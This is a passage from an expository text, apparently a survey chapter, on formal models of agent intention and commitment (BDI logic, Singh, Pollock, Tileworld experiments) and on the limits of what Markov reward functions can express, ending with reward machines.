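The loss matters when the probabilities change. If a traffic report raises the chance of heavy traffic from 0.1 to 0.25, a robot with the full model switches to plan A. A robot with the reduced model still believes both worlds are possible, so it has no new reason to reconsider.

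### Defining an intention by what a policy achieves

Many learned agents have no explicit goals or intentions to inspect. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a way to attribute intentions to them by examining their policies. The environment is a Markov decision process, and a possible intention is a set of states S. A policy π has the intention of reaching S if, for every state s:

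P_π(reach S from s) = P_max(reach S from s)

The left side is the probability that an agent following π ever reaches S. The right side is the highest probability of reaching S under any policy. A designer can limit the comparison to a reasonable class of policies, for example by excluding those that make a car stop when nobody is near.

This definition maximises a probability, but the goal stays all-or-nothing. If S contains the states in which the robot has finished its round with a mean of at most 40 minutes, a policy that always takes 40 minutes and one that always takes 20 both satisfy the definition of intention. A policy that takes 20 minutes on 99% of rounds and 41 on the rest does not. The definition is the same as giving every success a utility of 1 and every failure 0, as in the simplest translation of a goal into a utility function.

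The equation also holds for things the agent cannot influence. If the sun will set whatever the robot does, every policy reaches sunset with the highest possible probability, so every policy counts as intending it. The 1990 theory had a similar consequence, since realism makes every expected event a GOAL. The equation also makes some side effects intended. If every successful delivery requires pressing the lift button, and every press leads to a delivery, a policy that intends one also intends the other.

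Cano Córdoba deals with the first problem by measuring *agency*, which is the gap between the best and worst policies:

agency = P_max − P_min

A second measure, the *intention quotient*, gives the agent's position within that gap:

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the best policy delivers parcel 7 with probability 0.9, the worst with probability 0.1, and the robot's own policy with probability 0.7. Agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. For the sunset, agency is zero, so the quotient is undefined. To assess several states, Cano Córdoba averages the quotients, weighting each by its state's agency. This is the same as dividing the sum of the P_π − P_min by the sum of the P_max − P_min.

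He tested the method on a simulated accident. A car hits a pedestrian at a crossing, where a parked truck blocks the view and a puddle makes the road slippery. He had programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, so he knew the right answer. The method reports an intention if the quotient is at least 0.75 and the average agency is at least 0.5. Both figures were too low for the accident alone. The method then generated batches of five variations with the same movements but a different puddle, a more or less cautious pedestrian, or no truck.

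| Sequences analysed | Intention quotient | Average agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the accident) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The figures for the variations are averages over five runs. With 21 sequences, the method correctly found evidence that the car intended the collision. But the agency figure only just reached its threshold, and Cano Córdoba describes the thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary. The case shows that the method can detect an intention deliberately programmed into a car.

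An agent with an open-ended objective may fit the original definition badly. A robot that trades parcels against minutes will sometimes skip a distant parcel and sometimes accept a slower round to deliver one more, so it maximises neither the probability of delivering all ten nor the probability of finishing within any particular time. Cano Córdoba lists a trade-off among several goals as one reason an agent may fall short of the best policy for each, and the quotient allows for this by giving partial credit. However, a quotient of 0.75 for one set of states does not show what the robot was trading against it, or at what rate.

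## Commitment compared with maximising at every step

A robot could calculate the expected utility of its plans before every step and always follow the best one, without needing to hold on to any intention. A persistent goal instead restricts when the agent may change its mind, even if a better option turns up. Whether this restriction is worth having depends on how much time and computation reconsidering takes, and how often it would change the agent's decision.

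### Singh's objection to persistence

Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, argues that Cohen and Levesque cannot justify their conditions for dropping a goal. In his example, Joe intends to go to Mars, then realises he does not want to suffer through the training. Joe does not believe that he has reached Mars or that he never will, so the definition requires him to keep the goal. The relativised version may not help, because if Joe's reason for going was to be in the history books as a pioneer of interplanetary travel, he may still want that.

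A designer could loosen the conditions, for example by letting Joe drop a goal that has become too expensive. Singh thinks that this leads to a more general rule, and his argument has three steps:

1. Cohen and Levesque's two conditions are special cases of the maxim "keep an intention as long as its expected utility is positive". If the agent believes that it has succeeded or that it never will, further effort has no benefit.
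2. An agent that follows this maxim must work out at every moment whether each intention is still worth having.
3. An agent that works out what is best at every moment has no use for intentions.

The persistent goal is therefore too strict as written, and the principle that would justify it makes intentions redundant.

The first step holds in only one direction. Under the maxim, an agent should stop when it has succeeded or cannot succeed, but Joe should stop too, and the persistent goal does not require him to. Cohen and Levesque could reject the maxim and defend their conditions in another way, for example by arguing that the two beliefs are easy to check. The second step is also open to doubt, since an agent could follow the maxim approximately by watching for a few signs that an intention is no longer worthwhile.

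The third step is convincing if thinking takes no time. If thinking does take time, a stored intention saves the agent from repeating a calculation that would usually give the same answer. Singh agrees, and takes it for granted that commitment helps agents that cannot think fast. But he objects that defining commitment as persistence does not capture this benefit.

### Commitment as a budget

Singh proposes to measure commitment by the effort an agent is willing to make. Commits(x, p, c) means that agent x is committed to achieving p to level c, and x intends p if c is above zero. Four rules govern the level:

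- When the agent deliberates and adopts an intention, c equals the utility it expects from achieving p.
- Each action the agent takes for p reduces c by the cost of the action.
- An agent with an intention must eventually act on it or deliberate again.
- If every available action for p costs more than the remaining c, the agent must eventually deliberate.

Suppose that delivering parcel 7 adds 10 to the value of the morning and the robot expects to succeed with probability 0.8, which gives a starting commitment of 8. Each trip to the fourth floor uses up 3, so two failed trips leave 2, which is not enough for a third. The robot must then deliberate about whether to drop the intention or adopt it again with a new budget, and it need not count the 6 it has already used against the parcel.

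Suppose that after the first trip the robot learns that the recipient has probably gone out for the day, so a second trip has only a 0.1 chance of success. The trip is worth 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2. A robot that recalculates at every step will not make the trip. Singh's robot has a budget of 5 left and may make the trip unless it happens to deliberate first. A robot with a persistent goal must keep the goal after this trip and every later one, for as long as it believes success is possible.

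Recalculating also uses resources. If each trip has eight points at which the robot could reconsider, and news this bad arrives on one trip in five, constant reconsideration saves an average of at most 2/5 = 0.4 per trip. It is worthwhile only if each of the eight reviews uses less than 0.05.

The definition of utility in Singh's model needs a correction. It adds up the utilities of all the futures in which p comes true, each multiplied by its probability, so it includes benefits that have nothing to do with p. If the morning is worth 20 without parcel 7 and 30 with it, and the chance of delivery is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 × 30 = 15. The attempt adds only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot would be willing to spend three times what the attempt is worth. The example above avoids this by counting only the value that the delivery adds.

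Singh also wants agents to be no more committed to their means than to their ends, since there is usually more than one way to reach an end. Going to Mars is Joe's means of becoming famous. In the model, everything Joe does to get to Mars also counts as something he does to become famous, at least until he next deliberates, so each action reduces both budgets. Joe can start with a larger budget for Mars than for fame, but once his budget for fame runs out, he can't take another step towards Mars without deliberating.

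### Agents with limited time

Bratman and colleagues proposed an architecture in which a filter protects existing plans, but an override mechanism lets some conflicting options through for deliberation. The designer decides what triggers the override. A robot on its way to the fourth floor might ignore a message about a slightly faster route, but stop and think if it hears a fire alarm. The robot spends its time reconsidering if the override is too sensitive, and misses good opportunities if it is not sensitive enough.

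A filter like this will sometimes remove an option the agent would have chosen after thinking about it, so its justification, like that of stable intentions in general, depends on its long-run results. Bratman later conjectured that judging habits of reconsideration purely by their consequences may be better suited to designing planners with limited resources than to explaining what makes people's planning rational.

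Herbert Simon's *satisficing*, from 1955, limits the search for options. A satisficer sets a threshold and accepts an option that reaches it. This differs from having a threshold goal, which means having no preference among results beyond the threshold. A satisficer may prefer a better option but stop looking because the search takes too long. (Some researchers also favour limited optimisation as a safety measure, which is a separate argument.)

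A threshold can itself come from maximising. Suppose the robot needs one minute to work out each new route, and each route saves a random amount of time between 0 and 20 minutes, with all amounts equally likely. If the best route so far saves s minutes, one more route improves on it by an average of (20 − s)²/40 minutes. The robot should stop searching once this is no more than the minute it would spend:

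(20 − s)²/40 = 1, so s ≈ 13.7

If each route took only a tenth of a minute to work out, the threshold would rise to 18. The robot can calculate these thresholds only if it knows how good the routes tend to be. Simon's approach requires less knowledge, because an agent can start with a guessed threshold, raise it if good options are easy to find, and lower it if they are not.

### Pollock's argument against optimal plans

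In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that a sophisticated agent in the real world usually has no best plan to find. He first claims that agents should choose plans rather than single actions. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once may be the best single action, even though it risks damaging the springs, because carrying only one leaves the other behind. But if there is time for two trips, the best plan is to carry them separately.

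Choosing between plans by expected value causes a new problem, because an agent that may adopt only a plan that no competitor beats can adopt almost none. It can almost always improve a plan by adding a step that serves some unrelated goal. For example, an office robot has to deliver a copy of a document to one of two offices. Delivery to office 1 is worth 5, delivery to office 2 is worth 4, and recharging its battery afterwards is worth 3. "Deliver to office 2 and recharge" is worth 7, so it beats "deliver to office 1", but it loses to "deliver to office 1 and recharge", which is worth 8.

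A plan for the rest of an agent's existence would need no additions, but no real agent could construct one. If the agent distinguished situations by only 300 yes-or-no properties, the plan would have to specify an action for each of 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations. Pollock compares this with an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

Pollock also gives a puzzle in which a complete policy is impossible to write out but the best plan is easy to find. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, which earns $100 if it works. Half of the blocks are greasy. The arm always removes a clean block, but it removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The agent gets 300 chances to press a button and can pay $1 between presses to look at the table. The first press of a button earns an average of 0.55 ×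 $100 − $2 = $53. If it fails, the block must be greasy, so a second press earns an average of only $8. The agent should therefore press each button once and never look. People find this plan quickly, but none of the planning programs Pollock surveyed could solve the problem.

His alternative is for the agent to keep a *master plan*, which combines all the plans it has adopted and not yet carried out. The agent considers changes to it, such as adding a cheaper petrol stop and deleting the old one. If M is the master plan and C is a change, the agent makes the change if and only if it increases the expected value:

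EV(M with C) − EV(M) > 0

Unlike a satisficer, this agent accepts any plan that improves on doing nothing, and it replaces that plan whenever it finds a better one, even if the improvement is small. Its plans are stable only because it examines a few changes at a time.

The office example compares a plan that includes recharging with one that does not, which weakens it. If the robot evaluates both deliveries against the same master plan, office 1 scores higher, by 5 to 4. Pollock's own rule uses this kind of comparison. The example therefore shows that partial plans need to be compared against a common background, which is compatible with maximising expected utility.

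A defender of maximising can also include the cost of thinking in the utility. Take the earlier robot that had no best route, because more planning always brought its mean delivery time closer to 30 minutes. Suppose that each unit of planning counts as much as 0.01 minutes of delivery time, and that n units are needed to reach 30 + 1/n. The total is then:

30 + 1/n + n/100

This is lowest at n = 10, where it equals 30.2, so there is a best amount of planning even though there is still no best route.

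Pollock could reply that a real agent does not know in advance how much it will gain from more planning. Estimating this takes more thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on the estimate. The designer can stop this regress by doing the work beforehand. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian call an agent *bounded-optimal* if no other program its hardware can run would do better in the environments it will face. Such an agent's program may use simple rules of commitment, which the designer chooses using expected utility so that the agent need not calculate it at every step.

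### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

The best rule for when an agent should deliberate depends on its environment, and researchers have tested this in simulation. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot on a grid with tiles, holes and obstacles. The robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear unpredictably. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and its environment to compare rules.

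In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) simplified this world by removing the tiles, so an agent scores by walking to a hole. The agent knows where the holes are and plans a route to one at a time. A *bold* agent completes its plan before making another, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and how long planning took. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the total value of the holes that had appeared.

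Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because bold agents kept walking towards holes that had disappeared.

A simplified calculation shows why the time spent planning matters as well. Suppose the nearest hole is always ten steps away. A bold agent plans once and discovers only on arrival whether the hole is still there. A cautious agent plans before every step and turns to a new hole, also ten steps away, if the old one has gone. One unit of time is the time taken by one step, and the last two columns give the average number of holes reached in 100 units.

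| Time to plan | Chance that a hole survives each unit of time | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 99% | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 90% | 2.9 | 1.3 |

When planning is quick, the better strategy depends on how fast the holes disappear, as in the experiments. When planning takes as long as a step, the bold agent does better in both worlds, because the cautious agent takes twice as long to cover the same distance and the hole often disappears before the agent reaches it.

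A bold agent can be more committed than an agent with a persistent goal. By definition, an agent must drop a persistent goal once it believes that success is impossible, so an agent that sees its hole disappear must give up on that hole. But the definition does not specify how often the agent must check. Two agents with the same persistent goal could behave differently if one checks the hole at every step and the other only on arrival.

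Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge later studied agents that decide as they go whether to reconsider their intentions. Ideally, an agent would deliberate exactly when doing so would change its intentions. It cannot know this without deliberating, so it needs a way to estimate whether deliberation is worthwhile that takes less computation. In one approach, the agent treats deliberation as an action and compares its expected utility with that of carrying on. Simari and Parsons report in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* that Schut and Wooldridge considered several methods and used a Markov decision process to optimise the choice.

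These experiments compared commitment strategies with each other. Simari and Parsons wanted to know how far BDI agents fall short of the best possible behaviour, which a Markov decision process can in principle supply. Even the simplified Tileworld has too many states for this. On an n × n grid, the agent can be in any of n² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole:

number of states = n² × 2^(n²)

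A 4 × 4 grid has 1,048,576 states, a 5 × 5 grid has 838,860,800, and a 7 × 7 grid has more than 10¹⁶, so they used approximations. Some included only the one, two or three nearest holes. Another covered the area around the agent with four overlapping 4 × 4 grids, used the solution for a grid of that size to find an action for each, and took the action with the highest expected utility. They compared these approximations with Schut's adaptive BDI agent, running each model 20 times at every rate of change.

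The approximations did better than the BDI agent on a 7 × 7 grid, but worse on a 20 × 20 grid. Simari and Parsons describe this work as preliminary. The result on the larger grid shows that a simple planner with a good rule for reconsidering can outperform an optimiser that has to ignore most of the world. It does not show that commitment is better than maximising, because none of the approximations maximised over the full problem.

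### Translating between policies and intentions

*On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) also compares the two kinds of agent theoretically. In the paper, an "intention" is a state that the agent has committed to reach, and an "i-plan" is the sequence of actions it plans to take to get there.

To turn a policy into an i-plan, the designer starts at the agent's current state and follows the policy, assuming that every action has its most likely outcome. The path ends at a local maximum, a state with a higher value than those around it. This state becomes the intention, and the actions along the path become the i-plan. To turn a set of i-plans into a policy, the designer assigns each state on their paths the action that the i-plan specifies there. The agent does nothing in all other states, so the resulting policy is usually poor.

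Simari and Parsons prove that an agent's i-plan will follow the optimal policy if the agent chooses both its intention and its i-plan by maximising expected utility and breaks ties in the same way as the policy. The result depends mostly on the agent choosing its intention this way. A BDI agent normally selects an intention first and then looks for a plan, so to select the best intention it would have to know the cost and the chance of success before planning. Simari and Parsons see this as the reason BDI agents struggle to behave optimally.

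The two agents must also value rewards in the same way. One formula in the paper divides the reward at step i of a plan by i:

V = R₁/1 + R₂/2 + R₃/3 + …

Suppose an agent can get a reward of 10 after one step or 24 after three steps, but not both. Under this formula, the first plan is worth 10 and the second is worth 24/3 = 8. In a Markov decision process that multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step after the first, the first is worth 10 and the second is worth 24 × 0.81 ≈ 19.4. An agent following the i-plan would therefore pursue the nearer reward, while an agent following the policy would pursue the later one.

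Even an i-plan that follows the optimal policy contains less information than the policy. If the robot plans to take the lift to the fourth floor and the lift stops at the third, the i-plan has no action for that situation, but the policy does because it covers every state. The translation also leaves out rewards and desires, which Simari and Parsons set aside because their only role is to determine policies and intentions. Two reward functions with the same optimal policy can therefore produce the same i-plans, even if the second-best alternative differs between them.

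The comparison also weakens the second step of Singh's argument. An agent with a complete policy can maximise expected utility without deliberating at every moment, because it does all the calculation in advance and then looks up each action. It also needs no rule for keeping intentions, because new observations within the model never require a new plan. This works on a 4 × 4 grid, but on larger grids, where nobody can compute the policy, the agent has to plan as it goes and needs some rule for when to stop planning.

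### Choosing intentions by their net benefit

Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, make maximising part of the definition of a rational BDI agent. Their agent has a value for every set of desires and a cost for sets of actions. An intention pairs an action with the result it is meant to achieve. The benefit of a set of intentions I is:

ben(I) = value of the desires that I would satisfy − cost of the actions in I

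The agent's beliefs must be consistent, and so must the results it intends. It must believe that it can perform the actions and must not believe that any intended result is already true. No other permitted set of intentions may have a higher benefit.

In one example, an agent in Paris wants to be in London, to stop being hungry and to have a good meal. It intends to take a taxi to the airport, eat there and fly. These intentions have a value of 1,100 and a cost of 590, so their benefit is 510. Taking the bus and eating takeaway food would cost 540, but without the good meal the value would fall to 1,035 and the benefit to 495.

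Then a friend in London promises the agent dinner at a fine restaurant. The agent no longer needs the airport meal, so the bus and the takeaway now give 1,100 − 540 = 560. Eating at home before taking the bus also gives 560. The agent therefore drops the taxi and the airport meal. When sets of intentions are equally good, the agent must choose the one that keeps the most old intentions and, if they are still tied, the smaller one. Here both sets contain three intentions and keep only the flight, so the agent may choose either.

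Stability therefore has the lowest priority. The agent would replace all its intentions for a gain of 1, and would keep an old one only if doing so lost no benefit. Grant and colleagues prefer small changes because they take less effort and make the agent more predictable to others. Both reasons would justify giving up some benefit. A designer could represent this by subtracting a penalty for each intention the agent replaces. If the penalty were 30, replacing the taxi and the airport meal would incur a penalty of 60, more than the gain of 50, so the agent would keep its original plan.

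Such a penalty would make the agent change its plans less often, but it would not reduce calculation. Grant and colleagues prove that checking whether a better set of intentions exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their rules require an optimal set after every change of belief. They describe their model as somewhere between continual optimisation and the view that agents should reconsider only occasionally, but the model does not represent time, so it cannot account for the time spent deliberating.

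Their rules also cover orders from outside. If the agent's boss tells it to phone a customer to arrange a meeting, and this would satisfy none of the agent's desires, one rule adds the meeting as a new desire. Its value equals that of all the existing desires combined, 1,100, so that making the call becomes part of an optimal set. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is arbitrary and that others would work, but the choice affects later decisions. The call costs 50, so its benefit is 1,050, compared with 560 for the whole trip to London. If the agent later found that it could not do both, it would cancel the trip to make the call, although the boss had not said which mattered more.

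## What reward functions can and cannot express

An operator who wants a robot to keep improving could reward each improvement. Suppose the robot has a score for each day, v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on, and its reward on day t is the gain vₜ₊₁ − vₜ. Unlike a series of persistent goals, this reward needs no target or rule for adopting new goals.

### Rewarding each gain

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the robot's total reward is:

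(v₁ − v₀) + γ(v₂ − v₁) + γ²(v₃ − v₂) + …

If the scores stay within fixed limits, we can regroup the terms by score. The starting score v₀ appears once, with a minus sign. Every later score appears twice: v₁ is multiplied by 1 and by −γ, v₂ by γ and by −γ², and so on. Each pair has a common factor of 1 − γ, so:

Σₜ≥₀ γᵗ(vₜ₊₁ − vₜ) = −v₀ + (1 − γ) Σₜ≥₁ γᵗ⁻¹vₜ

The robot cannot change v₀, so it maximises the discounted sum of the scores. Rewarding gains in the score therefore ranks policies exactly as rewarding the score itself does. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ add up to 1, so if the highest possible score is M, the total cannot exceed M − v₀. The robot gets that much only if it reaches M immediately and stays there.

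With γ = 0.9 and a maximum score of 10, three robots get these totals:

| Daily scores | Total reward for gains |
|---|---|
| 0, 10, 10, 10, … | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, …, 9, 10, 10, … | 6.5 |
| 0, 10, 0, 10, … | 5.3 |

The robot that improves every day for ten days does worse than the one that improves once and stops. Many operators would accept this because they want improvement for the sake of a high score. An operator who values continued improvement for its own sake has written the wrong reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) distinguishes how someone writes a goal from what it means, and treats two utility functions as having the same meaning when they refer to the same preference ordering. In this sense, "reward the gain" and "reward the level" mean the same thing.

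Small changes to the formula matter a lot. If the designer rewards gains but ignores losses, the robot whose score alternates between 0 and 10 gets about 53 in reward, far more than the others. The robot then has a reason to let its score fall to 0 so that it can raise it again.

Another variant is γvₜ₊₁ − vₜ, which multiplies the new score by γ. Everything after v₀ now cancels, so every policy gets a total of −v₀ and the robot has no reason to prefer one over another. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding terms of this form to another reward does not change which policies are best, which makes them useful as hints during learning. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that edit summaries of the shape of data, and considers rewarding each step's improvement. Over a fixed number of steps without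 discounting, such rewards add up to the total improvement. With discounting they do not, so the paper suggests rewarding only the final result or adding these hints.

### Scores without an upper limit

Some scores can grow for ever, such as the total number of parcels delivered. Three common ways of adding up the rewards can give different results. The table applies each to the gains of four robots that start from zero.

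| Score after t days | Undiscounted total | Discounted total (γ = 0.9) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | infinite | 10 | 1 |
| 2t | infinite | 20 | 2 |
| √t | infinite | 2.9 | 0 |
| 15 from day 1 onwards | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The undiscounted total cannot rank the first three robots, although one improves twice as fast as another. The discounted total ranks all four, but it puts the robot that improves once and stops above the one that gains a point every day forever. Raising γ to 0.99 reverses that order, because the daily gains then add up to 100. The discounted total can still be infinite. If the score doubles every day and γ is 0.9, the score grows faster than discounting shrinks it.

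The average reward is the limit of the total after n days divided by n. When the rewards are gains in a score v, this is the limit of (vₙ − v₀)/n, the score's long-run rate of growth. It distinguishes one point a day from two, but ignores anything that happens in a finite period and gives zero to growth as slow as √t. It also gives zero to every score with an upper limit. A robot's percentage of punctual deliveries can rise by at most 100 points, and 100/n approaches zero, so a robot that raises its percentage from 50 to 99 does no better than one that never improves. If the designer rewards the percentage itself, the average distinguishes a robot that settles at 99 from one that settles at 50, but not one that reaches 99 in a week from one that takes ten years.

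Bowling and colleagues use a comparison that avoids some of these ties. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some day onwards, its expected running total of reward is never lower. A running total of 2t therefore beats t, and √t beats a constant 15 because it is higher after day 225. They prove that a policy with a higher average reward always wins. If the averages are equal, one policy can still win by accumulating more reward.

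Some policies remain unranked. Suppose one robot delivers on days 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and another delivers on days 2, 3, 6, 7 and so on. They take turns leading forever, so neither robot's total stays at least as high as the other's.

### Tasks that depend on earlier steps

A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The reward for gains is Markov if the state includes the score. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of courses of events. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

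One of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. The four acceptable policies each move in a single direction from every square, so a policy that goes left in some squares and up in others is unacceptable. No way of rewarding individual moves makes all four acceptable policies better than every other policy.

A smaller case, modelled on another of their examples, makes the reason visible. A robot visits building 1 every morning and building 2 every afternoon. In each, it can inspect the lift or the stairs. The operator wants one lift and one staircase inspected each day and does not mind which building is which. The state records only the building. A Markov reward gives separate amounts for each inspection in each building, and the value of a policy is a weighted sum of the two amounts it collects, with weights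 that depend only on γ. Therefore:

V(lift, stairs) + V(stairs, lift) = V(lift, lift) + V(stairs, stairs)

Both sides contain the same four amounts. If the acceptable policies on the left are worth 10 each, the unacceptable ones on the right add up to 20, so at least one of them is worth 10 or more.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient method that finds a Markov reward for a task in a known environment or shows that none exists. It uses linear programming to search for rewards that rank the acceptable policies above those that differ from them by a single action. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and sets of less similar policies were less likely to have one. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments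 but no single reward that works in both.

These results depend on what counts as a task. If the task is to follow a fixed policy that specifies one action in each state, a Markov reward always exists, because the designer can assign 1 to that action and 0 to any other. But to write this reward, the designer must already know what the robot should do in every state.

### Conditions for a Markov reward

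The reward hypothesis, that rewards can represent all goals, comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. To find out when it is true, Bowling and colleagues start from preferences among *histories*, which are finite records of everything the agent has observed and done, and gambles on them. If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, some utility function u represents them. The designer can then reward each step t after history h by the gain in utility:

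r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Without discounting, the gains add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. The four conditions are therefore enough for the hypothesis to hold if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Such a reward can handle the robot that inspects lifts and stairs, because the afternoon's reward can depend on what happened in the morning.

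A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two possible continuations, A and B, and put the same step t before each. The condition requires that:

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Here γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. A first step can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but cannot reverse it. The inspections violate this because the operator's ranking of the two continuations reverses depending on the first step. Stairs are the better choice for the afternoon after a lift in the morning, and the lift is better after stairs.

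Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with discount factors γ(t) represents preferences if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions. They state the conditions in terms of preferences, without assuming utilities. Their account also excludes one of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Such policies produce the same histories, so an agent that ranks policies by their histories must rank them equally. Whether this is a limit of reward depends on whether an operator can reasonably care what a robot would have done in a situation that never arises, as someone who certifies robots for use in other buildings might.

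*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops the more general case, where an agent's ranking of future plans may depend on its whole past. It starts from preferences that also compare plans across different pasts, since separate rankings for each history do not include these comparisons.

### Several objectives and aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward function to rank all policies as the designer would, not just identify the best one. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find. This demanding standard partly explains why they conclude that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks they examine.

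Their result for several objectives is that if any Markov reward reproduces the ranking, a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Suppose a robot visits one of two customers each day and chooses the first with probability p. The operator wants the worse-served customer to get as many visits as possible on average, so the best choice is p = 1/2. A Markov reward of r₁ for visiting the first customer and r₂ for the second gives an expected daily reward of:

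pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂

If r₁ and r₂ are equal, every value of p is equally good. If they differ, the robot should always visit the same customer. So no weights make the even split better than every other choice. Skalse and Abate prove similar results, apart from trivial cases, for lexicographic priority, for meeting as many thresholds as possible, and for maximising one expected total subject to a minimum on another.

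They also consider risk. In their example, a designer might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Maximising the expected square root of the total reward can represent this preference, since the safe option scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble scores √11/2 ≈ 1.66. But if the agent has already collected 100, the safe option scores √105 ≈ 10.247 and the gamble scores (√111 + √100)/2 ≈ 10.268, so the agent should gamble. The right choice depends on past rewards, which a Markov reward cannot take into account unless the state records them.

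Skalse and Abate prove the general result for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable courses of events in the same way, one total is the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. This rules out taking the square root of the total. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached in only one way. There the state determines the whole past, so the designer can attach any value to each endpoint.

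Some forms of risk aversion also conflict with utility over histories. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximises its average total minus a penalty for variance. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth condition and say that adding information to the state overcomes it. This works for choosing the best policy in their example, but such preferences can also violate independence. If the penalty is twice the variance, a guaranteed total of 2 is better than a guaranteed total of 0. An even gamble between them has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −1 and is worse than a guaranteed 0. No utility over histories can produce this ranking, however much information is added to the state.

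### Tasks about what the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate's third class consists of *modal* tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must avoid states from which it could not return, but it never has to actually return.

Suppose the delivery robot can enter a cellar whose door locks behind it in one building but stays open in another building. Entering the cellar breaks the instruction only in the first building, but a reward function that assigns a number to "enter the cellar" must use the same number in both. If the designer knows the building, they can list every place from which the robot cannot return and penalise entering those places. Skalse and Abate prove that some ordinary reward always works in a given environment. But unless the modal task is trivial, no single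 reward works in all environments, so the designer would have to explore each new building before writing a reward for it, which the robot was supposed to do.

BDI logic does better here. In Rao and Georgeff's branching-time logic, the instruction is a short formula:

inevitable □(optional ◇(at depot))

The formula requires that, from every point on every path, some continuation leads back to the depot. It is the same for both buildings. Like a reward, a utility over histories cannot express this requirement, because a robot that enters the cellar and stays there has the same history whether or not the door is locked.

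The table separates the limits of Markov rewards from those of utility over histories. It assumes that the state and the history contain only what the examples describe.

| Objective | Markov reward | Utility over histories |
|---|---|---|
| A high score, as soon as possible | Yes | Yes |
| One lift and one staircase each day | No | Yes |
| The expected square root of the total | No | Yes |
| As many expected visits as possible for the worse-served customer | No | No |
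| Being able to return, in any building | No | No |

The fourth objective violates independence. Always visiting customer 1 and always visiting customer 2 are equally bad, but tossing a coin at the start to choose between them is better, because each customer then gets half the visits on average. If the operator instead cares about how many visits each customer actually gets, the coin toss is as bad as either policy, and a utility over histories can represent the preference.

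### Reward machines

When a Markov reward fails for lack of memory, the designer can add some. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a way to do this with a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states and rules for moving between them. It has four parts:

- a finite set of machine states
- a starting state
- a rule that gives the next machine state after each step in the environment
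- a reward function for each machine state

For the inspections, the machine needs three states: "morning", "checked a lift" and "checked stairs". It starts each day in "morning" and moves to the matching "checked" state after the robot's first inspection. In "checked a lift", it gives a reward of 1 for stairs and 0 for another lift, and in "checked stairs" it does the reverse. Then it returns to "morning".

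The robot's new state combines the state of the building with the state of the machine. The reward depends only on this combined state and the robot's action, so it is Markov again, and standard learning methods apply. Toro Icarte and colleagues also let the agent see the machine's rules. After one inspection, the robot can then work out what reward the same action would have earned in every other machine state, and learn from all of them at once. In their experiments, agents that used this structure needed less experience and learned better policies.

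A machine with a finite number of states cannot keep a count that may grow without limit, so it cannot track whether a robot that may collect any number of crates has later returned exactly that many. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the approach to pushdown machines, which also have a stack, a memory where the machine adds and removes items at the top. Such a machine could add an item for each crate collected and remove one for each crate returned.

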